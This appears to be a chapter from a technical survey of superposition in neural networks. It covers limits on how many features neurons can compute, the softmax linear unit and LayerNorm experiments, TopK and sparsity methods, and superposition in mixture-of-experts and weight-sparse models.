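Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found similar codes in a small ReLU network that only had to identify which inputs were active. A Bloom filter is a data structure that marks each stored item by switching on several shared bits, and it reports an item as present only if all of its bits are on. Gibson's network behaved much like one, although Gibson cannot fully explain its mechanism.

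### How many features neurons can store and compute

The number of sparse features that a layer of n neurons can store grows exponentially with n. But Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that, for a broad class of tasks, the layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. With 1,000 neurons, this is about 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors.

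Their argument is based on how much information the weights must hold. If an architecture must be able to output m′ features in any order, given suitable weights, then each of the m′! orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, which require 22 bits. For large m′, the weights must hold roughly m′ log₂ m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m′ can therefore be at most on the order of n²/log n.

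Adler and Shavit extend the proof to networks that make some errors and to lists of pairwise ANDs, where each output is 1 only if two particular inputs are both 1. They also construct networks that compute any list of m′ such ANDs exactly with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons when only a few inputs are active at a time, so the limit is nearly the best possible.

It applies to architectures that must be able to compute any list in the family. A single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for computing the AND of every pair of features. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

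Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two features in its subset are. The AND of features 1 and 2 is the average activation of all neurons connected to both. Suppose each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. If only features 1 and 2 are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If features 1 and 7 are active instead, only the neurons that also connect to feature 7 output 1, so the average is about 0.1 rather than 0. The errors stay small as long as few features are active.

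A network of this kind needs on the order of √m neurons for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are already in superposition. It makes about m²/2 ANDs available, far more than the square of its number of neurons. This does not contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, because the task is fixed and the weights that read out each pair do not count as part of the network.

The logarithmic factors can be enormous. If the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons grows as the eighth power of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. The proof therefore has little bearing on networks of practical size.

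Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear map can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Recovering "French and about cooking" from a layer with a linear readout therefore does not show that the network learned to compute this combination, or that later layers use it.

The required width also depends on what counts as success. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a random code needs for a layer of threshold units to read out every pairwise AND. If k of m features are active, and k is small enough compared with m, the code needs about 16k log m dimensions for the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, but only 8k log m for all the outputs to be correct with high probability. These figures assume a threshold midway between the values for one and two active features. The best threshold lowers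 them to 4k log m and 2k log m.

The two criteria differ because outputs share features, so errors tend to occur together. If one input in 1,000 produces 5,000 wrong outputs and the others produce none, the expected number of errors per input is 5, although 99.9% of inputs have none. All four figures count only the dimensions of the stored code. Every AND still has its own output unit, so a low figure does not mean that a few neurons did the computation.

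Training does not always find the circuits that these proofs describe. The codewords that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, though their network works with continuous values instead of ANDs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the all-pairs AND task and found dense circuits, whereas the circuits in the proofs connect each neuron to only a small share of the features. Adler and Shavit's construction sends the inputs for each output to a particular set of shared neurons, and a later study by Adler and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on sparse ANDs.

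## The softmax linear unit and the features it hid

In toy models, features share neurons when the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. To get one feature per neuron, a designer could therefore choose an activation function that makes the interference worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this in language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. Their function, SoLU, made more neurons look interpretable, but it may also have hidden other features in activations too small to notice.

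### A function that favours concentrated patterns

GELU, the usual activation function in language models at the time, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid depends only on the neuron's own input. SoLU uses softmax instead, which gives each neuron a share that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Softmax depends on the neuron axes, and its exponentials strongly favour the largest inputs. For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), softmax gives the first neuron a share of 0.95, so SoLU returns (3.79, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but each neuron's share is a quarter, so SoLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The concentrated pattern keeps 95% of its length, while the spread-out one keeps 25%. In a layer with thousands of neurons, an evenly spread pattern would shrink almost to zero.

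Large activations also suppress small ones. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so two neurons can stay active together while the weaker ones drop to nearly zero.

SoLU also distorts the output of a neuron that represents two features. Suppose each feature adds 2 to the same neuron's input, and the layer's other three neurons receive 0. The neuron outputs 1.42 when one feature is active and 3.79 when both are. A linear readout that is correct for each feature alone would need 2.84 when both are active, so the actual output is a third too high. This error occurs only when both features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

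### How LayerNorm restored performance

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Larger models lost more performance.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, the step that centres and rescales a vector, directly after SoLU. With this addition, SoLU models of 1 to 64 layers performed as well as ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, although nobody had tuned the training settings for SoLU. The SoLU models did somewhat better on arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but showed no consistent difference across tasks.

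However, LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression. For example, the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) involves all four neurons. Their softmax shares are 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06, so SoLU shrinks the pattern to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). These values have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25. LayerNorm, without its learned gains and constants, subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1) again.

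The recovery is exact only because this example is so symmetrical, but the rescaling is general. Multiplying all of LayerNorm's inputs by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged. The denominator of softmax is the same for every neuron, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

A model that applied x · exp(x) to each neuron separately and then used LayerNorm would therefore compute the same outputs, apart from numerical details. The softmax denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers interpreted.

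Some competition between neurons remains. Suppose the layer has a fifth neuron, and the other four still receive (1, 1, −1, −1). If the fifth neuron's input is 0, the first two neurons' outputs after LayerNorm are 2.12 higher than those of the next two. If its input is 4, the difference falls to 0.04. The spread-out pattern therefore remains clear after LayerNorm unless a single neuron is strongly active, which almost erases it.

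Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models may have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons would dominate whenever they are active, and features spread over many neurons would have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

### Rating 660 neurons

To measure interpretability, the researchers compared a SoLU model, including the extra LayerNorm, with an ordinary model at each of five depths (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They drew 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

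For each neuron, the rater typically saw 20 passages in which the neuron was strongly active, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, raters found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. The gap was about 25 percentage points at all four of these sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. This difference is about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be due to chance.

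The researchers do not know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, they suggest, which are hard to recognise in two minutes. But this should also have lowered the score of the ordinary 64-layer model, which scored about the same as smaller models. They also suggest that something about deep models or their training might weaken SoLU's effect.

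Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm alone may therefore provide some of the benefit, though 60 neurons give only a rough estimate.

One of the three raters found only about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two, but all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations.

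Some neurons had a clear role. In the one-layer SoLU model, one neuron responded to base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights directly show which next tokens it makes more likely, and this neuron favoured fragments of random mixed-case strings. In larger models, one early neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another to it in Dutch and a third to it in Afrikaans, while a middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. The researchers had previously made almost no progress in understanding the early MLP layers of ordinary models.

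### What the strongest activations leave out

The rating study considered only passages in which a neuron was strongly active, so a neuron that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others could appear monosemantic.

SoLU makes this problem worse because it exaggerates the difference between strong and weak activations. In a layer of four neurons where the other three receive 0, an input of 4 gives an output of 3.79 and an input of 0.8 gives 0.34, so a fivefold difference in input becomes an elevenfold difference in output. An activation function can therefore raise the interpretability score by making the weaker features less visible, even if the neuron still responds to all of them.

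Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to their paper. They had hoped that if a neuron was monosemantic when strongly active, it would usually be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about architectures designed to make large activations monosemantic. They now consider monosemanticity at large activations a poor guide for designing such architectures.

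Many of the same researchers later used a broader test on an ordinary one-layer model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) divided the activations of each neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum, and sampled texts from all of them. A blinded rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater could not even suggest what the typical neuron represented. The model used ReLU, so these results do not show how SoLU neurons would have scored.

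More recent language models show a similar pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied neurons in Gemma 3 4B alongside features from transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features. They scored each unit by how distinctive the texts that activate it are. Neurons and transcoder features scored about equally on texts from their strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably relative to the transcoder features' scores when the texts came from the full range of activations.

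Some transcoder features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In one layer, the typical feature of this kind was active only about a third as often as its neuron. One would expect this if the neuron's strong activations represent one feature and many of its weaker activations have other causes, although the transcoder's training, which favors sparse features, could also contribute.

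Strong activations can still explain much of what a model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the largest neuron activations at each token and trained a linear map to correct the MLP block's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model that used transcoders. A neuron's largest activations are therefore worth studying, but they are not enough to show that the neuron is monosemantic.

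### The "left" and "right" neuron

Elhage and colleagues also compared texts that activated neurons in their SoLU models at different levels, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more texts unrelated to the apparent feature activated the neuron after LayerNorm than before it, though most did so only slightly.

One author tested this impression on a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the effect was large.

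The earlier examples show how LayerNorm could produce this result. Before LayerNorm, the first neuron's activation is 3.79 for the input (4, 0, 0, 0) and 0.44 for (1, 1, −1, −1), so the second is 12% of the first. After LayerNorm, the activations are 1.73 and 1, so the second is 58% of the first. LayerNorm can thus move a text that produces a spread-out pattern from the bottom of a neuron's range to the middle.

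However, LayerNorm would enlarge these weak activations whether they represented useful features or noise. The "left" and "right" test suggests that unrelated activity reaches the next matrix at considerable strength, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. A more direct test would be to remove this activity and measure how much the predictions worsen.

### Hidden features or easier training?

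The stronger argument for hidden features comes from performance. The models got worse with SoLU, which suppresses spread-out patterns, and recovered with LayerNorm, which lets these patterns through again. Elhage and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm had probably allowed superposition to return through small activations. They considered this the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons, though only circumstantial. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues also describe LayerNorm as "smuggling" superposition past SoLU, but rely on the same 2022 experiments.

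LayerNorm might instead have made the models easier to train, which was why the SoLU researchers originally added it. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) had already put a LayerNorm in the same position in ordinary GELU transformers, together with several other changes, in *NormFormer*. A model with 125 million parameters and all the changes reached a perplexity of 15.88 (lower is better), compared with 16.14 with only this LayerNorm removed and 16.37 with none of the changes. GELU does not suppress spread-out patterns the way SoLU does, so LayerNorm must have helped in some other way. Shleifer et al. argue that the added steps make gradients more equal in size across layers.

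This benefit looks too small to explain the whole recovery. Perplexities of 15.88 and 16.14 differ by about 0.016 in training loss. In the SoLU experiments, a 5% difference in model size corresponded to a loss difference of roughly 0.01, so a model 30–50% smaller would have a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 higher. By this estimate, LayerNorm's usual benefit would account for less than a quarter of the performance that SoLU lost. The comparison is crude because the two papers used different models and data.

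SoLU may also cause a training problem that GELU does not. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so if 10,000 neurons have similar inputs, SoLU multiplies each input by about 1/10,000. This could easily happen at the start of training, when the weights are random, and the MLP block would then contribute almost nothing. The problem would be worse in wider layers, which might explain why SoLU alone hurt larger models more. LayerNorm would fix the problem even if the model had no features in superposition.

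Replacing LayerNorm with multiplication by the same fixed number for every token could separate the two explanations. This would correct the overall scale but leave spread-out patterns weaker than concentrated ones. If performance stayed low, superposition would be the more likely explanation. Without such a test, hidden features plausibly explain the recovery, but easier training could explain much of it.

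If the hidden features are real, they are a particular problem for anyone trying to list all of a model's features. The many confusing neurons in an ordinary layer make it obvious that the list is incomplete, but a researcher who looks only at a SoLU layer's activations before LayerNorm might believe that the clear neurons account for everything. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features.

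### Later tests of competition between neurons

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025), Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues added SoLU and LayerNorm to small image classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by nearly 50% in networks built from MobileNet blocks but hardly changed in those built from ConvNeXt blocks. The researchers concluded that the MobileNet designs depend on interference between features.

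The experiment does not isolate interference very well. When the MobileNet-style blocks used LayerNorm instead of batch normalisation, the drop was only 17%, so much of the damage depended on the type of normalisation. The researchers also applied SoLU to each block's output, just before it was added to the residual stream, whereas the language models used it on the MLP's hidden neurons. In one MobileNet model, features overlapped more when SoLU was used, the opposite of its intended effect. The study did not test whether individual neurons became easier to interpret.

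Other researchers have used stricter competition between neurons in language models. A TopK activation function keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to exactly zero, so a later rescaling step cannot bring them back. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. They argue that SoLU's softer suppression cannot guarantee monosemantic neurons.

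In a test of interpretability, a language model described each of 100 neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the TopK model and 67% accurate for an ordinary model with equally wide layers, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that strict competition makes neurons easier to interpret, at least in a small model. But an activating text's chance of selection was proportional to the strength of the activation, so the test gave less weight to weak activations, where unrelated features are more likely to appear. The TopK model also needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model with 1,024.

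The drop in performance is clearer in *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), which applies TopK to the vectors passed between layers. The models kept only the 64 largest of each vector's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in all but the last two of their 24 layers. Perplexity rose from 11.76 to 14.96 in the narrower model and from 9.33 to 11.63 in the wider one. The wider TopK model therefore did about as well as an ordinary model of half its width. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 33%, compared with 64% for the ordinary model of the same width.

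In return, each coordinate responded to a narrower range of tokens. A narrow range does not prove that a coordinate is monosemantic, because the coordinate could respond to a few unrelated words. The drop in performance resembles that of SoLU without LayerNorm, and here too it may be partly due to difficulty in training. Takahashi and colleagues found that training went much better when they introduced the restriction gradually.

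Competition between neurons does not guarantee that they will be monosemantic, even when only one can be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained models with this constraint, which rules out superposition, and some neurons still responded to several features. They argue that a language model can often reduce its loss more by using a neuron to represent several features ambiguously than by using it for one feature and ignoring the others.

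## Giving features more neurons, and where sharing remains

SoLU and TopK discourage features from sharing neurons, but they don't make room for more features. Suppose N features must all pass through a layer with d dimensions, where N is larger than d. The features' capacities, as Scherlis and colleagues define them, add up to at most d, so they average at most d/N of a dimension per feature. A constraint on the network can change how this capacity is divided among the features, but it can't raise the total above d.

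A constraint can therefore stop features from sharing this layer only by dropping features or adding dimensions. This applies to each part of the network separately, so a constraint that ends sharing in one layer can leave it in another. Suppose a transformer uses 10,000 features and has 4,000 neurons in an MLP block and 1,000 dimensions in its residual stream. Widening the MLP block to 10,000 neurons could give every feature its own neuron, but the residual stream would still carry ten features per dimension.

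The argument applies only to sharing that a shortage of dimensions makes necessary. Some polysemantic neurons form even in layers with enough neurons for every feature, and a change in training can prevent this without dropping features or adding dimensions.

### A penalty that drops features

The easiest way to remove superposition from a toy model is to penalise activity in its hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues did this by adding λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss. Superposition disappeared, but the model's loss was higher. They suggest that the penalty removes features whose importance is below some threshold.

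A short calculation shows where such a threshold could come from. Suppose a sparse feature of importance I has a neuron to itself, with the same weight w for writing and reading, and there are no biases. When the feature has the value x, the output is w²x, so the error adds I(1 − w²)²x² to the loss and the penalty adds λwx. Averaged over values of x from 0 to 1, the total is

I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2.

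Dropping the feature adds I/3 to the loss. Keeping it gives a lower loss for some w only if I is more than about 1.4λ. The feature's density doesn't affect this threshold, because both losses arise only when the feature is active. Features that are kept also come out too weak. A feature just above the threshold comes out at about two thirds of its true value, and one with an importance of 10λ at about 96%.

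For sparse features, the penalty favours aligning features with neurons, but not giving each feature its own neuron. Two features with weights of 1 and −1 to the same neuron incur no more penalty than two features with separate neurons. In this calculation, the penalty therefore ends that kind of sharing only when it makes the network drop enough features for each remaining one to have its own neuron.

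A language model could lose a great deal this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. They expected that removing superposition from real networks would be possible but would greatly reduce performance.

### Adversarial training

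An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to cause a large error. Superposition makes such changes more effective. In the toy model, output i (before its bias and ReLU) is the dot product of the input with row i of WᵀW. An attacker who can change the input by a distance ε does best by moving it along that row, which changes the output by ε times the row's length. Without superposition, the row contains a single 1 and has length 1. For five features in a regular pentagon, the row contains 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Its length is 1.58, so an attack of the same size changes the output by 58% more.

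Elhage and colleagues found that toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when superposition formed. Training the models on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's. The researchers found this approach unsatisfying and did not pursue it, partly because adversarial training takes a lot of compute.

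Later work on image classifiers suggests that the method is also unreliable. The true features of these networks are unknown, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated their number with sparse autoencoders. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

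Four equally used features give F = 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of effective features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but reduced it when the task was complex or capacity was limited. The pattern held in three types of network and on three image datasets. This count depends on what the autoencoder finds, but in toy models with known features it agreed closely with the true amount of superposition (a correlation of 0.94). Networks can evidently become more robust while packing in more features, which one would not have predicted from the toy-model results.

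### Two neurons for every feature

Jermyn and colleagues added dimensions instead. Their networks used 1,024 neurons, two per feature, to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Each feature was active on 1/64 of inputs, so about eight were active at a time. To test a neuron, they turned on one feature at a time and recorded the neuron's response. They called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

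The learning rate determined which of several equally good solutions a network reached. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the 512 features. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons.

Monosemantic neurons have negative biases, so the researchers started every bias near −1 to steer training towards such neurons. At first no neuron was active, so the gradient was zero and training could not begin. To fix this, they slowly shrank the biases towards zero during the first half of training, which let neurons start to respond. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had about the same loss as before. The method also worked for GELU networks, though they needed a more carefully chosen starting bias and small initial weights.

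The networks also had about the same loss and monosemanticity as the best ones trained with a penalty on absolute activations. The penalty needed careful tuning because a strong one hurt performance and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons. The starting bias avoids this trade-off because it affects which solution training finds without changing the loss being minimised.

Monosemanticity sometimes reduced performance when neurons were scarce. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, networks with negative starting biases did slightly worse than ordinary ones, but with more than 512 they did slightly better. This roughly fits the accounting argument, under which avoiding shared neurons should hurt performance only when there are too few neurons for every feature. However, there was no visible difference with 128 neurons or fewer, where the shortage was greatest.

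### A clean layer with a crowded input

Superposition remained in these networks' input, which held 512 features in 64 dimensions, or eight per dimension. Adding neurons could not change this, because a fixed random matrix compressed the features before they reached the neurons.

Because the input is crowded, even a perfectly monosemantic neuron can miss its feature when the feature is weak. A typical monosemantic neuron did not activate until its feature reached a value of about 0.4, because a weaker signal was more likely to be interference than the feature. When features were active a quarter as often, there was less interference and this threshold fell to about 0.3. Features with two neurons had more accurate outputs at high values, but the network still did not respond to weak signals.

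Making features denser had a larger effect. Monosemantic neurons began to disappear when about 16 features were active at a time, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and almost none remained at about 128. The number of neurons stayed the same throughout, so the limit came from the input.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons, and their number also grew with the number of input dimensions. There were 33 such neurons with 32 dimensions, 65 with 64 and 130 with 128. These neurons mainly compute a linear function whose rank cannot exceed the number of input dimensions, so neurons beyond that number would add almost nothing. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why the count is always slightly higher than the number of dimensions.

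Together, the leftover neurons pass between 9% and 16% of each feature's value to the correct output. Their combined map from features to outputs is close to a projection onto 64 dimensions. Such a projection preserves an average of 64/512, or 12.5%, of each feature, which is also a feature's average capacity when 512 features fully use 64 dimensions. These neurons seem to be there to raise the outputs slightly. A weak signal might still be a real feature, so the best estimate is a little above zero.

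Another version of the task is closer to an MLP block in a transformer. The network had to produce a different random compression of the 512 features, again with 64 numbers, instead of recovering each feature separately. Its input and output therefore both had eight features per dimension, much as an MLP block reads from and writes to a residual stream with more features than dimensions. The network still learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. If real MLP blocks behave the same way, researchers could find monosemantic neurons throughout a model even though features overlap in its residual stream.

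This result required a very wide layer, with 16 neurons for each input dimension, whereas a standard transformer has about four. The comparison also leaves out a transformer's ability to learn how features are arranged in its residual stream.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

The networks trained at low learning rates had twice as many neurons as features, yet many of their neurons were polysemantic, so training must have caused this. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case of the same effect, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

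The model resembles the toy model with an output ReLU, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty on absolute activations. Only one feature is active at a time. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Reducing the reconstruction error increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

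Sometimes two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have opposite signs, the features form an antipodal pair and can share the neuron without penalty. If the weights have the same sign, interference pushes one of the features away from the neuron.

With m neurons, two features start with the same largest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs differ half the time. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. The expected number falls to one only with about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

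The penalty on activity can end superposition by dropping features, but here it causes polysemantic neurons by concentrating each feature on a single neuron before interference has had much effect. This result probably depends on each input having only one active feature. If features that share a neuron were sometimes active together, the network would make errors on those inputs, and training to reduce the errors would favor separating the features.

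Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise inside the network as a cause of polysemantic neurons, because it can lead the network to store each feature redundantly in several neurons. But Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features. Noise can therefore make individual neurons harder to interpret while reducing superposition. Conversely, an intervention that makes neurons easier to interpret may have removed only the accidental sharing.

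### Compute as the real budget

Giving each feature its own neuron is hard because extra neurons require extra computation. In an ordinary layer, every neuron takes the same amount of computation on every input, even when it is inactive, so doubling the number of neurons doubles the computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but even a modest reduction made the loss much worse. For the same computation, smaller layers with all their connections did better than larger layers with some removed.

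Elhage and colleagues argue that models are limited by computation, and that the number of neurons matters only because computation grows with it in ordinary designs. In a model that uses computation only for active neurons, a neuron shared by two independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, would be active on 1.99% of inputs. Two dedicated neurons would each be active on 1%, for a total of 2%. Separating the features would therefore add very little computation, and only on inputs where the features would have interfered. In an ordinary layer, the same change would double the computation.

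In this view, superposition saves computation because features are inactive most of the time, but the model computes every neuron on every input. A model that skipped inactive neurons would save as much without making features share neurons.

Mixture-of-experts models achieve part of this. They divide their MLP neurons into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. For example, neurons that deal with German don't have to run on French text. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected these models to have less superposition. But they considered the ideal case too optimistic, and a real mixture-of-experts model has to switch on a whole expert at once.

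The argument applies to neurons but not to the residual stream. All the experts in a layer read from and write to the same stream, and every token uses all of its dimensions. Adding experts provides more neurons but no more stream dimensions, so features in the stream share dimensions as much as before.

### Superposition in toy mixtures of experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by turning the toy model with an output ReLU into a mixture of experts. Each expert compresses and reconstructs the features, and the model's output is a weighted average of the selected experts' outputs. The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total.

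| Model | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts selected per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Mixture | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixture | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixture | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts rose. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every feature density, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures therefore seem to have reduced superposition largely by representing fewer features. This comparison does not support Chaudhari and colleagues' suggestion that mixtures could be more interpretable without losing performance.

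It is also an unfair test of the compute argument, because the mixtures used only a quarter or a fifth as many dimensions on each input as the dense model. In a second set of experiments, both kinds of model used the same number of dimensions per input, so the mixtures had more in total. Features generally overlapped less in the mixtures, and the average loss fell as the number of experts rose. This is what the compute argument predicts, but these models had only two or three features.

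In one example, a model with two features had three experts of one dimension each. In the best version, one expert handled inputs with only the first feature, another handled those with only the second, and the third handled inputs with both. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a version that sent every input to the same expert.

In principle, such a division could remove superposition entirely. If at most five of 100 features are active at once, a model could have a separate five-dimensional expert for each possible set of five. The computation for each input would be small, but the model would need about 75 million experts.

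With a more realistic number of experts, features still share dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature without overlap, and only 14 represented three or more without overlap. Each model's experts had 100 dimensions in total, but each input passed through only one expert, whose ten dimensions had to represent whichever features were active. Giving each expert a particular set of features at the start of training reduced the number of experts with no overlap-free feature to 335.

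The measure of features per dimension also has limits. It adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of dimensions, with an adjustment for how often each expert runs. A value of one does not rule out overlap, since two directions of length 1 at 60° in a plane overlap and still give that value. Bereska and colleagues add that rescaling the weights can by itself change a measure of this kind.

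These toy models have no residual stream, so the router receives all the original feature values. A transformer's router reads them from the stream, where they interfere with one another. The experts' hidden dimensions have no activation function, so "monosemantic" here means that a feature does not overlap with others, not that it lines up with a neuron. Chaudhari and colleagues mention two designs that aim to make experts easier to interpret, MoE-X and Monet, but do not measure superposition in either.

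### The same weights across more neurons

Another way to add neurons is to give each one fewer connections. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, split each neuron into several that each kept a different part of the original's input weights, and continued training. They removed the smallest weights so that the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

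In one task, 32 true-or-false inputs formed eight groups of four, called clauses, and the answer was "true" if all four inputs in at least one clause were true. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 88.7% when the split was random, and to 99.4% when it kept the inputs of each clause together.

Splitting neurons makes two clauses less likely to interfere. If each input goes to either half of a neuron at random, the probability that all eight inputs of two clauses end up in the same half is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. But the four inputs of a single clause stay together only about one time in eight. With eight original neurons, the chance that at least one half gets all four of a given clause's inputs is around 60%, which may be why random splitting did worse than splitting by clause.

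Kong and colleagues found that after splitting, features had higher capacity and their directions overlapped less, and that both changes were associated with higher accuracy. Splitting also improved image classifiers. The benefit was usually largest when there were many features per neuron, though in networks with eight neurons it stopped growing beyond about 16 clauses.

A shortage of neurons cannot be the whole explanation, though. When inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1. Eight such neurons could compute eight clauses, but training did not find this solution. Extra neurons may have helped here by making a good solution easier to find, as they did for Jermyn and colleagues.

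It is hard to judge from the number of nonzero weights how efficiently the network would run. Kong and colleagues argue that the approach suits modern chips, which are often limited by how fast they can move weights from memory. But these chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros disrupt this. Kong and colleagues describe their method as an experimental tool that is not ready for practical use. They did not test transformers, so there was no residual stream to examine.

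### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to small language models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so training determines which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues chose them at random. Widening such a model adds neurons and residual stream dimensions, while the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

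The constraint also gives the stream special axes, because it rules out general rotations. A neuron that reads from only one of 2,048 stream coordinates would generally have to read from all 2,048 after a rotation, which would take too many nonzero weights. Storing a feature in a few coordinates therefore lets other parts of the model read it with fewer connections.

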